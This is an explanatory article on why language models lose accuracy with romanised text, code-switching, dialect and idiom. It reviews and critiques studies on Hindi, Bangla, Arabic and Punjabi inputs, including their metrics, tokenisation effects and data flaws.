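# How romanised spelling, code-switching, dialect and idiom reduce the accuracy of language models

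## How people write to chatbots, and how a loss of accuracy is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, computer programs that have learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write replies. Many chatbot users type their own language in Latin letters instead of its usual script, switch languages within a conversation or sentence, and write in the dialect and idioms they speak. Models often do worse on such messages than on the same content in standard writing, sometimes while still replying fluently. The size of the loss of accuracy depends on the language, the model, the task and how researchers measure it.

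### Spelling, mixing, dialect and idiom

The *native script* of a language is the one its books and newspapers normally use, such as Devanagari for Hindi. *Romanised text* is text in a language such as Hindi or Arabic typed in Latin letters, usually without any fixed spelling. To ask "how are you?", a Hindi speaker may type *aap kaise hain* where a newspaper would print आप कैसे हैं. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Gap* that such a sentence is not an English translation, because its vocabulary, grammar and degree of politeness all belong to Hindi. *Transliteration* changes the script of a text without translating it. *Back-transliteration* converts romanised text back into its native script, as from *aap kaise hain* to आप कैसे हैं, and a program that does this has to handle inconsistent spelling. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using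 Transformer-Based Models* (2025) gives the example of the Urdu word for "what", which may appear as *kia*, *kya* or *keeya*.

Arabic speakers also use numerals as letters. In Arabizi, the common name for romanised Arabic, *7abibi* means "my love", and the 7 stands for ح, a letter it roughly resembles and whose sound English lacks. People spell words as they pronounce them, so spellings vary with pronunciation. In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) asked speakers from several countries to romanise the word رقيق ("thin"). Most of the Algerians and Moroccans typed *r9i9*, and most of the Lebanese typed *r2i2*.

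*Code-switching*, also called code-mixing, is the use of two or more languages in one message or sentence. Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, give the example *Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?*, "What do I have to do to get this loan?" Every word is Hindi except *loan*. Linguists call Hindi the *matrix language* of this sentence because it supplies the grammar, and English the *embedded language* because the speaker inserts a word from it. Some researchers also count a change of language from one message to the next as code-switching, which affects how they build tests.

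A *dialect* is a regional or social variety of a language with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. "You eat already or not?" is colloquial Singapore English for "Have you eaten?" Every word is English and the spelling is standard, but *already* marks the action as completed, as "have" does in standard English, and *or not* makes the sentence a question. An *idiom* is an expression whose meaning a reader cannot work out from its separate words. The Hindi idiom *pet se hona*, literally "to be from the stomach", means "to be pregnant" (Rekhta Dictionary, *peT se honaa*).

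### Why people write this way

Speakers of Urdu, Hindi, Bengali and Arabic began romanising their languages, or typing them in Latin letters, because early phones and computers supported little else. Most of that obstacle has gone, but the habit remains. *Aksharantar* (2022), which describes a large collection of transliterated words, notes that keyboards exist for many Indian languages but that most people are comfortable with the Roman one. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019), an account of how Google built its Gboard phone keyboard, reports that many Indian users strongly preferred Latin letters for languages such as Hindi even when they had a fully working Devanagari keyboard. People also widely romanise Urdu and Sindhi, although *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020) says their Arabic-derived script is relatively easy to put on a keyboard. In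 one Indian maternal health service, 83% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters.

Some people romanise for practical reasons. The Arabic speakers who explained their views to Keleg and colleagues mentioned typing speed and the nuisance of changing keyboards between languages; a few pointed out that some Arabs, especially those who grew up abroad, cannot read Arabic script. Formality also matters. Annotators in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) observed that casual mixing of Hindi and English is mostly in Latin script and would look out of place in formal writing. People who treat a chatbot as someone to chat with will write to it in the same casual way.

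Schooling also influences which language people use with chatbots. Pawagi et al. (2025) describe beginning programmers in India who ask for help in Hinglish, which puts English words into Hindi grammar, because the technical terms often have no natural Hindi equivalents and the documentation is mainly in English. On the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Aruba, secondary schools teach in Dutch. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) asked 42 students there which language they preferred in different settings. They most often chose the local creole, Papiamentu/o, with family and friends, Dutch at the university, and English with AI. The paper also cites earlier interviews in which multilingual users avoided languages that they did not expect a conversational agent to handle. If this is common, logs of real chatbot messages under-represent the writing that models handle worst.

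### One sentence with several difficulties

A constructed example puts most of these features into one line:

*mai pet se hu aur mere pair sooj gaye h*

In Devanagari the sentence would be मैं पेट से हूँ और मेरे पैर सूज गए हैं, which means "I am pregnant and my feet are swollen" and translates word for word as "I stomach from am, and my feet swollen gone are." This example is an illustration, not a reported failure of any model.

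The message is easy to misread in several ways. *Pet* (stomach), *pair* (feet) and *mere* (my) are also English words with different meanings. *Hu* and *h* are short spellings of हूँ and हैं, more fully written *hoon* and *hain*, but *h* could also stand for है, "is". *Pet se* is part of an idiom for being pregnant. A reader who knows every word but not the idiom will think the writer has a stomach complaint and swollen feet, and may give advice that is unsuitable for a pregnant woman. Such short spellings are fairly common. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, quote a woman who wrote *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye* to ask what she should and should not do in her eighth month.

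Before a model processes such a sentence, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into *tokens*, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The model receives only these numbers, in order. Developers compile the list in advance from a large sample of text, typically by joining letters that often occur together, so frequent words tend to get their own token and rare words tend to be split. *Pet* may well be a single token, the same one that appeared in thousands of sentences about cats and dogs in the model's training text, while *sooj* is more likely to be split. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English for the same content.

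### Counting what is lost

*Robustness* here means giving the same answer to the same content in a different form. A model is not robust if it gives the woman with swollen feet one answer when she writes in Devanagari and another when she writes in Latin letters, whichever answer is right. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is robust but useless. Khullar and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for whether a model gives one message the same label at different temperatures. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token.

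To measure the loss of accuracy, a researcher puts each question to the model twice, once in standard form and once in the varied form, and marks each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The *paired gap* is the mean of the differences:

gap = (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ − vᵢ)

where n is the number of questions, sᵢ the mark for question i in standard form and vᵢ its mark in the varied form. Each question contributes +1 (an answer lost), −1 (an answer gained) or 0, so the gap equals the losses minus the gains, divided by n. Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, subtract in the other direction, so in their "accuracy delta" a loss is a negative number. The *script gap* is the same idea applied to script: a model's score on native-script input minus its score on romanised input.

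Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in Devanagari and 74 right when the same questions are written in Latin letters. The drop of 6 percentage points doesn't show how many questions were marked differently, which matters to anyone who relies on the answers. The model may have lost 6 correct answers and gained none, or lost 12 and gained 6. It could even have lost 26 and gained 20, which would mean the change of spelling altered the marks of 46 questions.

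The split also affects how confident readers should be that the gap is real. If spelling made no real difference, each changed mark would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Six changes would then all go in the same direction about 3% of the time, while 18 changes would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6 about 24% of the time, so that result would not be surprising. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if researchers publish only the two averages.

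### Same content, or different people

All this assumes that the two versions of a question differ only in form, which a *parallel test* ensures by keeping the content the same. Khullar and colleagues took 453 English prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical test questions, and had GPT-4o translate each into six South Asian languages, in both native and romanised script. In *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues tested the recall of facts with the same queries in English, in Indian languages and in code-mixed form. Native speakers checked the versions for 11 language pairs.

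The alternative is to collect messages as people wrote them. The main data set of Khullar and colleagues consists of 3,153 such messages, sent on WhatsApp about pregnancy and newborn care, including 702 in romanised Hindi and 158 in Devanagari. Mostly different women used the two scripts, and those who typed in Latin letters may have asked different questions or described their symptoms more vaguely. A difference between the two groups' scores could therefore come from the script, the women, or both. In *Introducing IndQA* (2025), OpenAI similarly warns that the questions in its test of Indian languages and culture differ between languages, so a lower score in one language should not be read as weaker command of it.

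Parallel tests have the opposite weakness, since a person or program has to create the second version of each item. Das and colleagues made 8,400 test items from 700 English ones by replacing increasing numbers of words with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil ones and romanising the result. Two bilingual annotators per language judged whether the items sounded natural, and on average they agreed only moderately. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which also relies on word substitution, lists what its procedure misses, including inconsistent switch points, borrowed discourse markers (words like "so" and "well"), unsettled spelling and each speaker's own style of mixing. The tests may also contain the wrong kind of mixing. They mix languages within sentences, while the students Bush and colleagues observed changed language between messages and rarely within one. A loss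 of accuracy on sentences that nobody would type is of limited interest, although a study of 42 students on two islands cannot establish how people in Delhi or Cairo write.

A compromise is to take a real message, *normalise* it (rewrite it in a standard form), and compare a model's answers to the two versions. The spelling and code-switching in the original are authentic, but the comparison is valid only if the rewriting preserves the meaning. For example, rewriting the romanised Hindi *pet se hu* ("I am pregnant") as "I have a stomach ache" changes the question.

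### Scores that do not count facts

Much of the evidence uses measures other than the share of correct answers. When a model sorts messages into classes, such as emergencies and non-emergencies, *recall* for a class is the share of its true members that the model finds, and *precision* is the share of the model's picks that belong to the class. The *F1 score* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *Weighted F1* averages the F1 scores of all the classes in proportion to their size, so good performance on a large class can hide poor performance on a small one. For example, if 10 of 100 messages are emergencies and a model finds 5 of them with no false alarms, its weighted F1 is 0.94 even though its recall for emergencies is only 50%.

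For translation, researchers mostly use automatic scores. *chrF++* compares a translation with a human reference by counting the short runs of characters and words they share. *COMET* is a neural model trained on people's ratings of translations to predict how good a new one is. Neither counts true statements. A system that wrongly renders the example sentence as "I am not pregnant and my feet are swollen" will still earn a high chrF++ score, because its translation shares nearly every character with the correct version.

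## What Latin spelling removes, and how models split it into tokens

A Hindi speaker who types *kam* may mean कम ("less") or काम ("work"). A Devanagari consonant carries a short *a* unless a sign replaces it, so कम needs no vowel sign, while काम has the sign ा for a long vowel. Many people type both vowels as *a*, though some write *kaam* for "work". *Dawai kam kar rahi hai* most likely means "the medicine is working", but after a sentence about pain it could mean that the medicine is reducing the pain. Hindi also has two *d* sounds, one made with the tongue against the teeth and the other with the tongue curled back. People usually type both as *d*, so *dal* may be दाल ("lentils") or डाल ("branch").

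The same thing happens in Arabic. Keleg and colleagues give the example of *matar*, which in several dialects can mean "airport" or "rain", words that differ in vowel length. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (Mahdi, 2025) includes the social media comment *fesh takra?* ("What are you studying?"). Its *k* stands for ق, a sound made further back in the throat than the ordinary Arabic *k*, but the same letter can also stand for the ordinary sound.

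*5-DIALECTS-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) lists the Bangla letters that merge under the conventions of Avro, a popular program for typing the language. Short and long *i* both become *i*, short and long *u* both become *u*, and two nasal letters become *n*. These mergers matter less than they seem to, because speakers of modern standard Bangla pronounce the short and long vowels alike. The use of *a* for two different vowels, roughly "aw" and "ah", is more serious. The paper also includes aspiration (a puff of breath after a consonant) among the distinctions lost, although its own list keeps it by writing the aspirated *k* as *kh*.

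### One word, many spellings

Keleg and colleagues asked speakers of five Arabic dialects to romanise 210 common words, and collected about 21 answers per word. The average number of different spellings per word ranged from 3.8 among the Lebanese to 6.6 among the Algerians. One spelling was usually more common than the others. For example, 18 of the 29 Tunisian answers for قديم ("old") were *9dim*, seven were *gdim* and two were *kdim*, while *9adim* and *gdime* appeared once each. Long or common phrases can vary much more. Earlier researchers, whom they cite, found 69 spellings of *in sha' Allah* ("God willing") in a collection of Algerian comments.

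A model treats each spelling as a different string, so the training examples of a word are divided among its spellings. If Tunisians in general write as those 29 answers suggest, a model will encounter *9dim* about nine times as often as *kdim* and may learn it much better. The sound a character stands for can also depend on where the writer comes from. Some Egyptians, Lebanese and Tunisians in the survey typed *8* for غ, a sound like a French *r*, while some Algerians and Moroccans typed it for ه, an ordinary *h*.

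### Spellings that are also English words

The constructed message about swollen feet contained *pet*, *pair* and *mere*, three Hindi words that look English. In *din me do bar*, a common way to type दिन में दो बार ("twice a day"), every word looks English. Like *pet*, *do* is probably the same token in both languages, so the model has to work out from the neighbouring words that here it means "two". A long message provides plenty of context, but if a patient answers "how many tablets?" with only *do*, the question is the only context the model has.

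A comment in Mahdi's collection is ambiguous in a similar way: *el padel paddeli hyeti*, "padel changed my life". Padel is a racket sport, and *paddeli* is an ordinary Tunisian verb form meaning "changed for me", which the Arabic-script version spells with a *b*. A model that reads *paddeli* as a reference to the sport misses the verb, and so misses why the comment is positive. It is unknown how often such collisions cause errors. Mahdi did not count them, and Jawad and colleagues filtered out comments that contained a lot of English.

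### Fewer tokens, but less familiar ones

Jawad and colleagues found that romanised text needed fewer tokens than native script, or about as many, in the five models they tested. Llama-3.1-8B used 1.25 tokens per character for Bangla script and 0.40 for the same sentences in Latin letters. The figures were 1.15 and 0.42 for Mistral-7B, and 0.40 and 0.36 for Gemma-4-4B, whose tokeniser handles Bangla well. Computers store a Bangla character as three bytes, and a tokeniser with few pieces of Bangla in its vocabulary has to use the bytes themselves as tokens. Latin letters avoid this problem, so romanising shortens the input and leaves more room in the model's context window.

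Any harm must therefore come from which tokens the model gets. To take an invented example, a tokeniser might split *karna* (Hindi for "to do") into *kar* and *na*, but the abbreviated *krna* into *k*, *rn* and *a*. The two spellings then share no tokens, so the model must have learned separately that both sequences mean the same verb. Later stages of processing can still join the pieces into a recognisable word, as the next section describes.

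To test whether splitting does harm, Jawad and colleagues divided each sentence's token count in Latin letters by its count in Bangla script. In the four open models, after additional training, sentences with a higher ratio lost more COMET points when romanised. The slope ranged from 7.9 for Gemma to 60.9 for Llama, so a ratio higher by 0.1 went with an extra loss of between 0.8 and 6.1 points. Jawad and colleagues call this part of a "causal decomposition" and interpret it as a sign of damaging splits. However, the ratio also rises when the Bangla-script version needs few tokens, which tends to happen when its words are common. Such sentences are probably easy to translate in Bangla script, so their scores can fall further. A regression on the ratio alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the scores it uses also have problems, described below.

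### Seven models on Bangla in two scripts

*5-DIALECTS-BN* is the most detailed of these comparisons. Jawad and colleagues gathered 6,000 short utterances in five regional dialects of Bangladesh, mostly from YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. Chittagong has 1,900, Noakhali 1,500, Sylhet 1,200, and Barisal and Rangpur 700 each. Each entry is written in both Bangla and Latin script, translated into Standard Bangla and English, and labelled as opinion or factual. Fifteen linguistics students, three for each dialect, checked and corrected the entries.

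The test used about 100 items from each dialect and another 100 in Standard Bangla. Seven models received each item in both scripts and had to translate it into English, label it as subjective or objective, and rewrite it in Standard Bangla. Three of the models were closed (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) and four were small open ones. None was its developer's strongest model, so the results may not apply to the developers' strongest models.

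The main translation score was *BLEU*, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference. The table gives *zero-shot* results, meaning the prompt contained instructions but no examples.

| Model | BLEU, Bangla script | BLEU, romanised | Label F1, Bangla script | Label F1, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 | 40.1 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
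| GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 | 26.4 | 54.8 | 54.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 24.6 | 66.2 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 26.9 | 70.6 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 31.9 | 21.1 | 65.1 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.2 | 7.8 | 32.8 | 34.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.4 |

Qwen's translation scores don't measure its Bangla, because the scoring program could not read 91% of its native-script answers. The other six models lost between 6 and 16 BLEU points on romanised input. When rewriting in Standard Bangla, six models lost between 5 and 12 chrF++ points. Llama did not, but only because it answered most of the Bangla-script items in Latin letters and so scored very low on that script. The losses on the labels were small, and Mistral and Qwen did slightly better on romanised text. Jawad and colleagues' statement that romanised input did worse across all seven models and all three tasks is therefore too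 strong. A model can apparently miss much of a sentence's meaning and still detect that it expresses an opinion.

BLEU doesn't count correct translations, but Jawad and colleagues also sorted the outputs by type of error. Without examples in the prompt, complete mistranslations rose from 29% in Bangla script to 40% in Latin letters, and successful translations fell from 17% to 12%. These shares come closest to measuring a loss of accuracy, although they don't show how many individual sentences changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

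### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

The gap between Bangla script and Latin letters seems to remain even with 36 worked examples in each prompt. Gemini's average BLEU score falls from 44.9 in Bangla script to 36.5 in Latin letters. But these averages include Standard Bangla, on which Gemini drops from 49.1 to 8.6 when the text is romanised, and no other model scores above 7.4 on the romanised version. This is odd because Standard Bangla should be the easiest of the six varieties. Jawad and colleagues do not explain it, and a mistake in pairing sentences with their reference translations would produce the same pattern. Without Standard Bangla, Gemini's averages are 44.1 and 42.1, only 2 points apart. Gemma scores higher on the dialects when they are romanised, 32.3 against 27.7 in Bangla script, while GPT-4o-mini still loses 10 points and Llama 12.

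The zero-shot loss remains without the odd Standard Bangla scores, at least for the models with separate dialect scores. On the five dialects alone, Gemini's chrF++ score falls from 62.1 to 57.8 and Mistral's from 29.4 to 23.2. This loss of 4 to 6 points is the most dependable result in the study.

The results also change when the prompt tells the model to reason in steps before it answers, a method called *chain-of-thought prompting*. Five of the seven models then have higher BLEU scores on romanised input. Claude Haiku 4.5 rises from 25.4 to 32.5, Mistral from 9.9 to 11.6 and Gemini from 38.2 to 39.7, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemma gain half a point each. Only Qwen and Llama score lower. Reasoning in steps might help a model work out an ambiguous spelling, but the scores may instead come from a different task. Gemini's romanised scores exactly match the averages of a more detailed table in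 the appendix on all four translation measures. According to that table's caption, the model received Bangla script and had to write it out in Latin letters. If the caption is right, the comparison involves no romanised input.

By contrast, Jawad and colleagues report that when they rescored the outputs with chrF++ and COMET, Bangla script scored higher in all 19 pairings of model and method they compared. That count leaves some pairings out, since seven models under three kinds of prompt, plus four with additional training, would make 25.

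### Is the information really gone?

Jawad and colleagues attribute most of the loss to distinctions that romanisation permanently removes. In the first of two supporting experiments, they romanised the sentences with Avro; with ITRANS, which marks many distinctions by capital or doubled letters; and with ISO 15919, an international standard that marks them with accents and dots. The table shows the zero-shot chrF++ scores.

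| Model | Bangla script | Avro | ITRANS | ISO 15919 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 57.6 | 53.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2 | 43.2 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.0 | 23.0 | 14.8 | 16.9 |

Avro is the mildest of the three schemes for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, but Gemini loses more with Avro (4.63 points) than with ISO 15919 (4.24). Jawad and colleagues call Avro the mildest and conclude that their reported gaps are lower bounds. That would not follow even if Avro were the mildest for every model, because people who type freely don't follow any of these schemes, and their spelling could be harder or easier for a model than Avro's.

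The careful schemes do badly. GPT-4o-mini lost 20 points with ISO 15919 and 7 with Avro, even though ISO 15919 keeps long and short vowels apart, along with most of the consonants that casual spelling merges. If merged letters were the main problem, the loss should have been smaller with ISO 15919. Familiarity is a better explanation, since the training text probably contains a lot of Bangla typed roughly as Avro users type it, and very little with the dots that ISO 15919 puts under consonants.

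In the second experiment, Jawad and colleagues used a fixed set of rules to turn the Avro text back into Bangla script, then gave the result to two models. Gemini scored 62.1 on the original, 57.8 on the romanised text and 55.6 on the reconverted text. Mistral scored 29.4, 23.2 and 22.5. Since going back to Bangla script recovered none of the loss, they conclude that the information was gone. But the converter got 14% to 21% of the characters wrong and restored only 2% to 14% of the sentences exactly. The models were given Bangla full of spelling mistakes, so it is not surprising that they scored no better on it than on the romanised text.

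The experiment shows that fixed rules cannot recover the original, which is a weaker claim. A rule that always turns *a* into the same vowel will read every *kam* the same way. A reader who understands the sentence also considers which word fits:

P(काम | *kam*, context) ∝ P(*kam* | काम) × P(काम | context)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how often people who mean काम spell it *kam*, and the second is how likely काम is in this context. Suppose the context gives "work" a probability of 80% and "less" 20%, and that people spell काम as *kam* 40% of the time and कम as *kam* 95% of the time. The products are 0.32 for "work" and 0.19 for "less", so the probability of "work" is 0.32/0.51, or about 63%. A clearer context would bring it close to 100%. The intended word is unrecoverable only where the context leaves both readings open.

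In this study, annotators converted romanised sentences to Bangla script by pasting them into an Avro editor and correcting its mistakes by hand. The screen also showed a Standard Bangla translation, which helped them. Language models can use context in a similar way when they convert a message, as the section on medical triage describes.

### Training on 160 examples per dialect

Jawad and colleagues also gave the four open models additional training with *LoRA*, which adds a small number of new weights to a model and adjusts only those. They trained a separate version for each script on 160 examples per dialect. In Bangla script, Mistral rose from 16.2 to 73.6 BLEU, compared with 46.4 for Gemini without additional training, and the other three models reached between 64 and 69. The versions trained on romanised text scored between 52 and 62. They take this as evidence that training cannot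 restore information lost in romanised spelling.

The romanised scores are hard to believe. For Qwen, Gemma and Llama, in each of the five dialects and in Standard Bangla, the romanised BLEU score is exactly 12.0 points below the Bangla-script score, and the F1 score for the labels is exactly 8.0 points below. Separately trained models would not show the same drops in all eighteen cases. The romanised scores look as if they were calculated by subtraction, and they should not count as measurements until the pattern is explained.

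The romanised scores are also inconsistent with each other. In Bangla script, each model's chrF++ score is 7 to 9 points above its BLEU score, as one would expect for short sentences, but in Latin letters it is 21 to 27 points below. Mistral's romanised BLEU score of 61.6 would mean very good translations and its chrF++ score of 36.9 would mean poor ones, so both can hardly describe the same output. The paper's two romanised examples fit the lower score. In one, a model translated "Which place do you prefer for curd?" as "How is the sea in the morning?"

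Even the Bangla-script results may be too high. The test includes the sentence আমের জুস খুব পছন্দ করোং, which means "I like mango juice very much", but its reference translation is wrongly given as "I love my orange juice". A trained model produced exactly that translation. It could not have got *orange* from a sentence about mangoes, so it had probably seen the translation during training. Jawad and colleagues state that no training item appears in the test, but they removed duplicates only within each dialect, and some sentences occur in more than one. The same English translation could therefore be in the training set under Chittagong and in the test under Rangpur. If that happened often, the large gains come partly from memorised translations.

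### What Latin spelling adds

Romanisation can also show information that native script omits. Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, but people who romanise often type them. Arabic script also uses one spelling for words that speakers in different countries pronounce differently. For example, the Latin spellings *r9i9* and *r2i2* show two pronunciations of رقيق ("thin").

Keleg and colleagues tested whether Arabic speakers can tell from romanised spelling if a writer comes from their own country. They chose 189 Arabic-script sentences that were valid in the dialects of at least two of the five countries, and two people from each country romanised the ones valid in their own dialect. The same ten people then judged whether each romanised version came from someone in their country. Most of them recognised over 90% of their compatriots' versions, though the Algerians and Tunisians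 were more hesitant. They could often identify foreigners' versions too. For example, one Egyptian attributed 29 of an Algerian's 34 sentences to another country, although all 34 would have been acceptable Egyptian Arabic in Arabic script. Keleg and colleagues conclude that Arabic speakers who are fluent in romanised spelling can often guess a writer's dialect better from it than from Arabic script.

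The experiment used only sentences that gave few clues to their dialect in Arabic script, so its design favours Latin letters. There were only ten judges, all of whom had written some of the material, and they sometimes disagreed completely. Given the same 46 sentences by one Algerian, one Moroccan judge assigned 36 to another country, while the other Moroccan judge assigned none to another country and labelled 38 as Moroccan. Recognising the dialect is also different from recognising the word, although it can help. For example, a reader who can tell that the writer is Moroccan has reason to read *8* as *h*. Keleg and colleagues did not test whether a language model can use these clues. Still, the experiment is evidence against treating romanised text as native script with some information removed.

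### A small test in Tunisian Arabic

Mahdi tested seven language models on 100 social media comments in romanised Arabic. The models had to convert the comments to Arabic script, translate them into English, and classify them as positive, negative or neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash converted the script most accurately, with a *character error rate* of 0.15, meaning its output needed 15 single-character edits for every 100 characters of the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 and GPT-4o Mini had rates between 0.19 and 0.26. Mixtral 8×22B reached 1.29 and Qwen 3 reached 3.16. A rate above 1 means more edits than the reference has characters, so these two models must have produced a lot of extra text.

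Models that did well on one task did not always do well on another. Gemini also had the best translation score on METEOR, a measure that gives credit for synonyms, yet it labelled only 46% of the comments correctly. GPT-4o Mini, the weakest converter of the leading five, labelled 60% correctly, the highest share. Grok 3 converted almost as well as DeepSeek-R1, with a rate of 0.23 against 0.21, but translated much worse, with a METEOR score of 0.10 against 0.35.

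With 100 comments, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Mahdi wrote all the reference answers himself, and another Tunisian might have labelled some comments differently. The published averages of the F1 scores for the three labels are also too low. For example, GPT-4o Mini's scores of 0.69, 0.54 and 0.56 average 0.60, but the table gives 0.45, which is their sum divided by four. Most importantly, he did not give the models the same comments in Arabic script. Their mistakes may come from the Latin letters, the Tunisian dialect or both, and the test does not measure how much the spelling alone reduces accuracy.

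## Finding the right fact in stored knowledge and in search results

After a model works out what a romanised question means, it still has to find the answer, either in what it learned during training or on a web page that a search tool fetches. In the constructed example *kerala ka rajya phul kya hai?* ("What is Kerala's state flower?"), the answer is kanikonna, the yellow blossom of the golden shower tree. A model could misread *phul* ("flower") as *pul* ("bridge") and name a bridge. It could read the question correctly but fail to recall the flower and guess the lotus. Or its search tool could fetch a page about India's national flower, and the model would copy "lotus" from it.

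A model can give the same wrong answer whether it failed to recall a fact or its search tool fetched the wrong page. To find the cause, a researcher can ask the model to translate the question, which tests whether it interpreted the question correctly, and then ask the question in native script with search turned off, which tests whether it can recall the fact. The researcher can also look at the pages the search tool fetched. Researchers have rarely combined these checks, so it is often unclear which step failed.

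### One concept in two scripts

If a model kept separate knowledge for each script, a fact it learned from Devanagari text might be unavailable to someone who types Hindi in Latin letters. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent a word's meaning the same way in both scripts. They used *activation patching*, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another.

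A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. Suppose one prompt asks the model to translate the Hindi word for "elephant" into Italian, and a second asks it to translate the Malayalam word for "sun" into Italian, each after five solved examples. The researcher runs the "elephant" prompt and saves the activations for the last token of the Hindi word, from a chosen layer onwards. The researcher then runs the "sun" prompt, replacing the activations for the last token of the Malayalam word with the saved ones. If the model now writes the Italian for "elephant", the saved activations carried that concept. The researcher repeats this for each layer, and then again with the Hindi word in Latin letters.

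Saji and colleagues did this with 200 samples and Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The probability of the "elephant" answer followed nearly the same curve across the layers whether the Hindi word was in Devanagari or in Latin letters. The KL divergence between the curves, a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions, was below 0.01, as it was when they averaged the activations from several Indian languages. They conclude that the model understands romanised text about as well as native script.

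That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The prompts contained single words romanised by a program, and solved examples showed the model what kind of word to expect. Someone who types *dawai kam kr rhi h* ("the medicine is working") gives a model none of this help. The curves are also averages, so Latin letters could have made the model miss some words and recognise others without changing the result. Translating "elephant" also doesn't test whether a model can recall a fact about elephants. The experiment suggests that once a model has recognised a romanised word, it can use the same concept as for the native spelling, but it is weak evidence about how often a model will recognise the words in a hurried message.

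Saji and colleagues also found a link between the scripts when models generate text. They turned the activations of each layer into a guess at the next token, a technique called the *logit lens*. In the last few layers, the guess was sometimes a piece of the word in Latin letters before it switched to native script. This happened in six of the seven languages they measured, all but Chinese. It was very rare for the first piece of a word but happened up to about 20% of the time for the last piece.

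*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested full sentences and reached a seemingly opposite result. The researchers identified units inside a model that activate mainly for one language, and found that the units for native-script text were mostly different from those for the same sentences in Latin letters. The overlap, measured as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either, was typically below 0.3, and close to zero between romanised text and English. At 0.3, two sets of 100 units have 46 in common, so the paper's term "near-disjoint" is too strong for the highest values. Larger models that understood romanised text better showed the same separation.

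These findings are compatible. Verma and colleagues select units that respond mainly to one language, so they leave out units that respond to a concept in any language, which is where shared knowledge would be. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the selected units less than romanising it did, so they probably track spelling more than meaning. Verma and colleagues accept that a model can have shared meanings alongside script-specific units. Neither team tested whether a model could recall facts.

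### The same questions in three Punjabi scripts

People in Indian Punjab write Punjabi in Gurmukhi, and people in Pakistani Punjab write it in Shahmukhi, a form of the Perso-Arabic script. Many people type it in Latin letters online. In *Not Truly Multilingual*, Singh, Pawar and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 375 questions about pictures, with each question written in all three scripts and on subjects including festivals, landmarks and cultural objects. Each question had four options, and the model had to copy out the right one. Two native speakers of Punjabi or Urdu checked that the three versions of each question had the same meaning.

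The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each script, the percentage of questions that a model got right in all three, and the scores when the model did not see the picture.

| Model | Gurmukhi | Shahmukhi | Latin | Right in all three | Gurmukhi, no picture | Latin, no picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.9 | 88.5 | 92.3 | 85.6 | 71.2 | 66.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 84.5 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 73.6 | 67.2 |
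| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 86.7 | 86.9 | 78.1 | 74.1 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 83.5 | 79.4 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 71.2 | 63.5 | 61.1 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.0 | 58.4 | 65.1 | 41.3 | 40.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 62.1 | 45.9 | 60.3 | 27.5 | 46.9 | 34.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 58.9 | 45.6 | 59.7 | 28.0 | 36.8 | 32.8 |
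| Kimi-VL-A3B | 51.2 | 48.5 | 59.7 | 24.8 | 38.1 | 35.7 |

With pictures, the models scored lowest in Shahmukhi, averaging 68.6%, compared with 74.1% in Latin letters and 76.3% in Gurmukhi. The difference between Gurmukhi and Latin letters was statistically significant for only four of the ten models, and one of those, Kimi-VL, did better in Latin letters.

Without the pictures, the average gap between Gurmukhi and Latin letters grows from 2 points to 7, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it grows from 6 to 16. Pictures help by an average of 26 points in Latin letters, 21 in Gurmukhi and 18 in Shahmukhi, although Singh and colleagues describe the benefit as uniform. A picture of a festival may help a model guess the topic of a question it only partly understands. Most chatbot questions come without a picture, so the larger gap is probably more relevant. Its size is uncertain, though, because some of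 the questions can't be answered without the picture.

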